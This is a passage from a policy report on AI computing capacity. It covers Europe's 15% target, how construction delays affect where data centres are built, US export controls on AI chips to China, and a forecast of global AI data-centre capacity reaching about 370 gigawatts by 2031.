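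New hardware can also go unused. Haag cites Chinese news reports from March 2025 that up to 80% of China's newly built computing resources were idle. Local officials and investors had built data centres that did not meet industry standards or were too far from users to provide fast responses. A government trying to meet a hardware target could make the same mistake.

Quality is probably the most serious difficulty. If output has to come from the most capable models, European data centres can produce it only if an American company lets them run its model or Europe develops its own. *A Transformative AI Strategy for Europe* (2026), by an independent group of experts, focuses on guaranteed access to foreign models because a European one would be extremely expensive. The group nevertheless set the same 15% target in September, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *A Nobel laureate and a former EU commissioner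 say Europe has one year…* The two aims can support each other. Europe 2031 argues that foreign companies and governments would hesitate to cut off a continent that owns a meaningful share of the world's computing power. That is plausible, but it depends on who controls the chips, so counting them by location wouldn't be enough to test it.

### How delays change where companies build

Whether Europe approaches 15% depends partly on how attractive it is to build there. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate how profitable a new data centre would be in different countries, with a financial model covering construction, equipment, running costs, revenue, taxes and the time it takes to open. The Emirates and the United States rank highest, largely because major projects move fastest there. Germany ranks last and has the longest timelines.

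The model estimates that a one-year delay would cost a 100-megawatt American data centre more than $500 million over its life, or over 5% of its value. Doubling the price of electricity would cost less. Losing typical state tax incentives would cost about 60% as much as the delay, and moderate tariffs on AI servers about a third as much.

The ranking is very sensitive to these delays:

| Change | Effect on rank |
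| --- | --- |
| American projects take a year longer | United States falls to 5th, behind the Emirates, Finland, Canada and India |
| Indian projects open a year sooner | India rises from 5th to 2nd |
| War delays projects in the Emirates by 18 months | Emirates falls to 4th |

A one-year difference in opening dates is therefore enough to close the gap between second and fifth place. The third case is plausible, since Iran attacked data centres in the Emirates in March 2026.

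*Tomorrow's market today*, an essay from the European Council on Foreign Relations, helps explain why electricity prices have such a small effect on an industry that uses so much power. A megawatt-hour cost about $95 on Europe's wholesale markets in 2025. Renting out a server full of the newest AI chips at Amazon's list prices could bring in about $8,540 for each megawatt-hour it uses. Large customers probably pay much less, and the rent also has to cover the chips, but electricity would still be a small part of the cost. Getting power quickly is worth much more than the power itself costs.

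This ranking is useful for forecasting where companies will add capacity, provided they care mainly about profit and can get permission to build. It does not measure existing capacity or output.

### Export controls

The United States restricts exports of AI chips to limit China's computing power, so it needs to estimate how much China has and how much it can make. In late 2026, for example, roughly 600,000 Nvidia H200s were in Hong Kong. If Huawei makes 200,000 Ascend chips a year, as the Commerce Department estimated for 2025, its annual production is at most about 150,000 H100-equivalents, and letting the H200s into mainland China would add as much computing power as four years of that production. If the higher independent estimate of 530,000 H100-equivalents is right, they would add only a little more than one year's production. The case for blocking the H200s is stronger under the first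 estimate, because China would have more trouble replacing them.

Officials who measured only arithmetic speed would underestimate how much text a large shipment of H20s could produce, because those chips are slow at arithmetic but have plenty of memory bandwidth.

Export controls also make China's capacity harder to measure. Haag writes that China has responded by evading the controls and building up its own production, and that it keeps both largely hidden. Estimates may therefore miss smuggled chips, which could make the controls appear more effective than they are.

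### A forecast of 370 gigawatts

Europe 2031 forecasts that the world's AI data-centre capacity will grow from about 30 gigawatts at the start of 2026 to about 370 gigawatts in 2031. It starts from an April 2025 projection of 435 gigawatts by 2030 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, but predicts slower growth because of bottlenecks in chip production.

The most important assumption is how quickly growth slows. Europe 2031 puts capacity growth at 3.4-fold a year in the past, about 2.2-fold now and 1.25-fold by 2031. If the growth factor falls by about 13% a year, from 2.2 to 1.25, capacity grows 12.5-fold in five years and reaches 375 gigawatts, close to the published figure. If the factor stayed at 2.2, capacity would exceed 1,500 gigawatts.

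Europe 2031 checks the result against the supply of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on advanced chips. It projects about 700 of them by 2031, enough to produce AI chips for 780–870 gigawatts from 2026 onwards if they made nothing else, or 390–430 gigawatts at half their capacity. The forecast requires about 340 gigawatts of additions, so it fits, but growth of 2.2-fold a year until 2031 would not. The check gives only an upper limit, because other parts of the supply chain, such as memory and packaging, or the electricity supply may not keep up.

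The regional shares are less certain than the total. Europe 2031 expects the following for 2031:

| Region | Default | Ambitious European policy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| United States | just under 70% | about 9 points lower |
| China | about 15% | about 1.5 points lower |
| Europe | slightly over 5% | 15% |
| Other countries | about 11% | slightly lower |

The European default comes from a database of existing and announced sites of at least 10 megawatts, which add up to almost 21 gigawatts by 2031. A share of 15% would require about 56 gigawatts. Europe 2031 assumes that companies will build most of the announced sites, which seems optimistic given how many American projects have been delayed. But companies haven't yet announced everything they will build by 2031. The ambitious policy doesn't change the world total, because the forecast assumes that chip makers are already producing nearly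 as much as they can, so Europe's extra chips would come from other regions' supply.

The amount of AI output a gigawatt can produce depends on the chips. Europe 2031 notes that China has 11.5% of the world's AI capacity in gigawatts but only about 5% in H100-equivalents, because its chips use more electricity for the same work. (Epoch AI's estimate by location is higher, at about 10%.) Europe 2031 prefers gigawatts because governments need them to plan electricity grids, and because Europe and the United States use the same hardware. Gigawatts are a reasonable measure for comparing those two regions if their chips are also of similar age. If Europe built most of its data centres in 2030 and 2031, its chips would be newer than average, and its share of output could exceed its share of power.

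Over time, gigawatts also understate growth in computing power. OpenAI's computing power per megawatt rose by roughly 30% a year in 2024 and 2025. If the whole world's hardware improved at that rate for five years, a 12-fold increase in electrical power would mean nearly 50 times as much computing power. Output could grow by much more or much less than that. Epoch AI calculates that output drops 40-fold between short and very long requests, so a shift to very long requests would cancel most of the increase unless the chips could reuse earlier input.
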